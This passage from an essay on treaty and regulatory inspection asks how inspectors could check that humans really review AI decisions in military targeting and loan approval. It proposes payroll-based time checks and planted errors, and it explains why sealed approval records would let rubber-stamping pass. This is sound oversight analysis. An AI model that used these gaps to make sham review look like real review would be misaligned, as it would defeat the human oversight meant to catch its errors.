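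Another weakness is timing, because a government at war is unlikely to let inspectors see its targeting videos until the fighting ends, and jamming may prevent it from sending hashes promptly. If a government could win the war in a week by automating, the threat of exposure a year later would do little to deter it. The method works better in long conflicts, where each side expects to answer for its conduct or wants the other to keep to the same limits.

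### How a rubber stamp would pass

Sealed records can show that a person pressed a button, but not whether they thought about it. If each of the reported 20-second checks in Gaza had produced a sealed record with an officer's name, a target and an approval, all of them would have passed inspection.

Inspectors could check for rushed reviews using a lender's payroll and the number of loans it approves, without reading any software. If a lender approves 12,000 loans a day with only eight reviewers, each loan gets at most 18 seconds, so the lender cannot have kept the three-minute rule. But a lender with eighty reviewers would pass this check even if they left each file open for three minutes without reading it.

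Counting how often reviewers overrule the AI is of limited use in checking their work. If the AI gets one decision in 1,000 wrong, a reviewer who handles 150 a day would come across a mistake about once every seven working days, so a careful reviewer and a careless one could both approve everything for a week. A quota of reversals would be worse, since reviewers could meet it by rejecting good applications.

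Researchers have suggested planting errors to keep reviewers alert, and inspectors could use the same method. An inspector could slip 20 obviously bad applications into a lender's queue over a month. A reviewer who normally catches half of such errors has about a one in a million chance of missing all 20, so missing them all would be strong evidence of rubber-stamping. The inspector would have to keep the test secret from the lender's managers, who might otherwise warn their staff.

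An army could not safely put false targets into a live system, because an officer who failed the test might fire on them. It would have to test officers in exercises, where they know nobody will die and someone may be watching. Treaty inspectors could therefore check the quality of human review fairly well in a bank, but in a war they could check little more than whether an officer was present and had enough time to decide.
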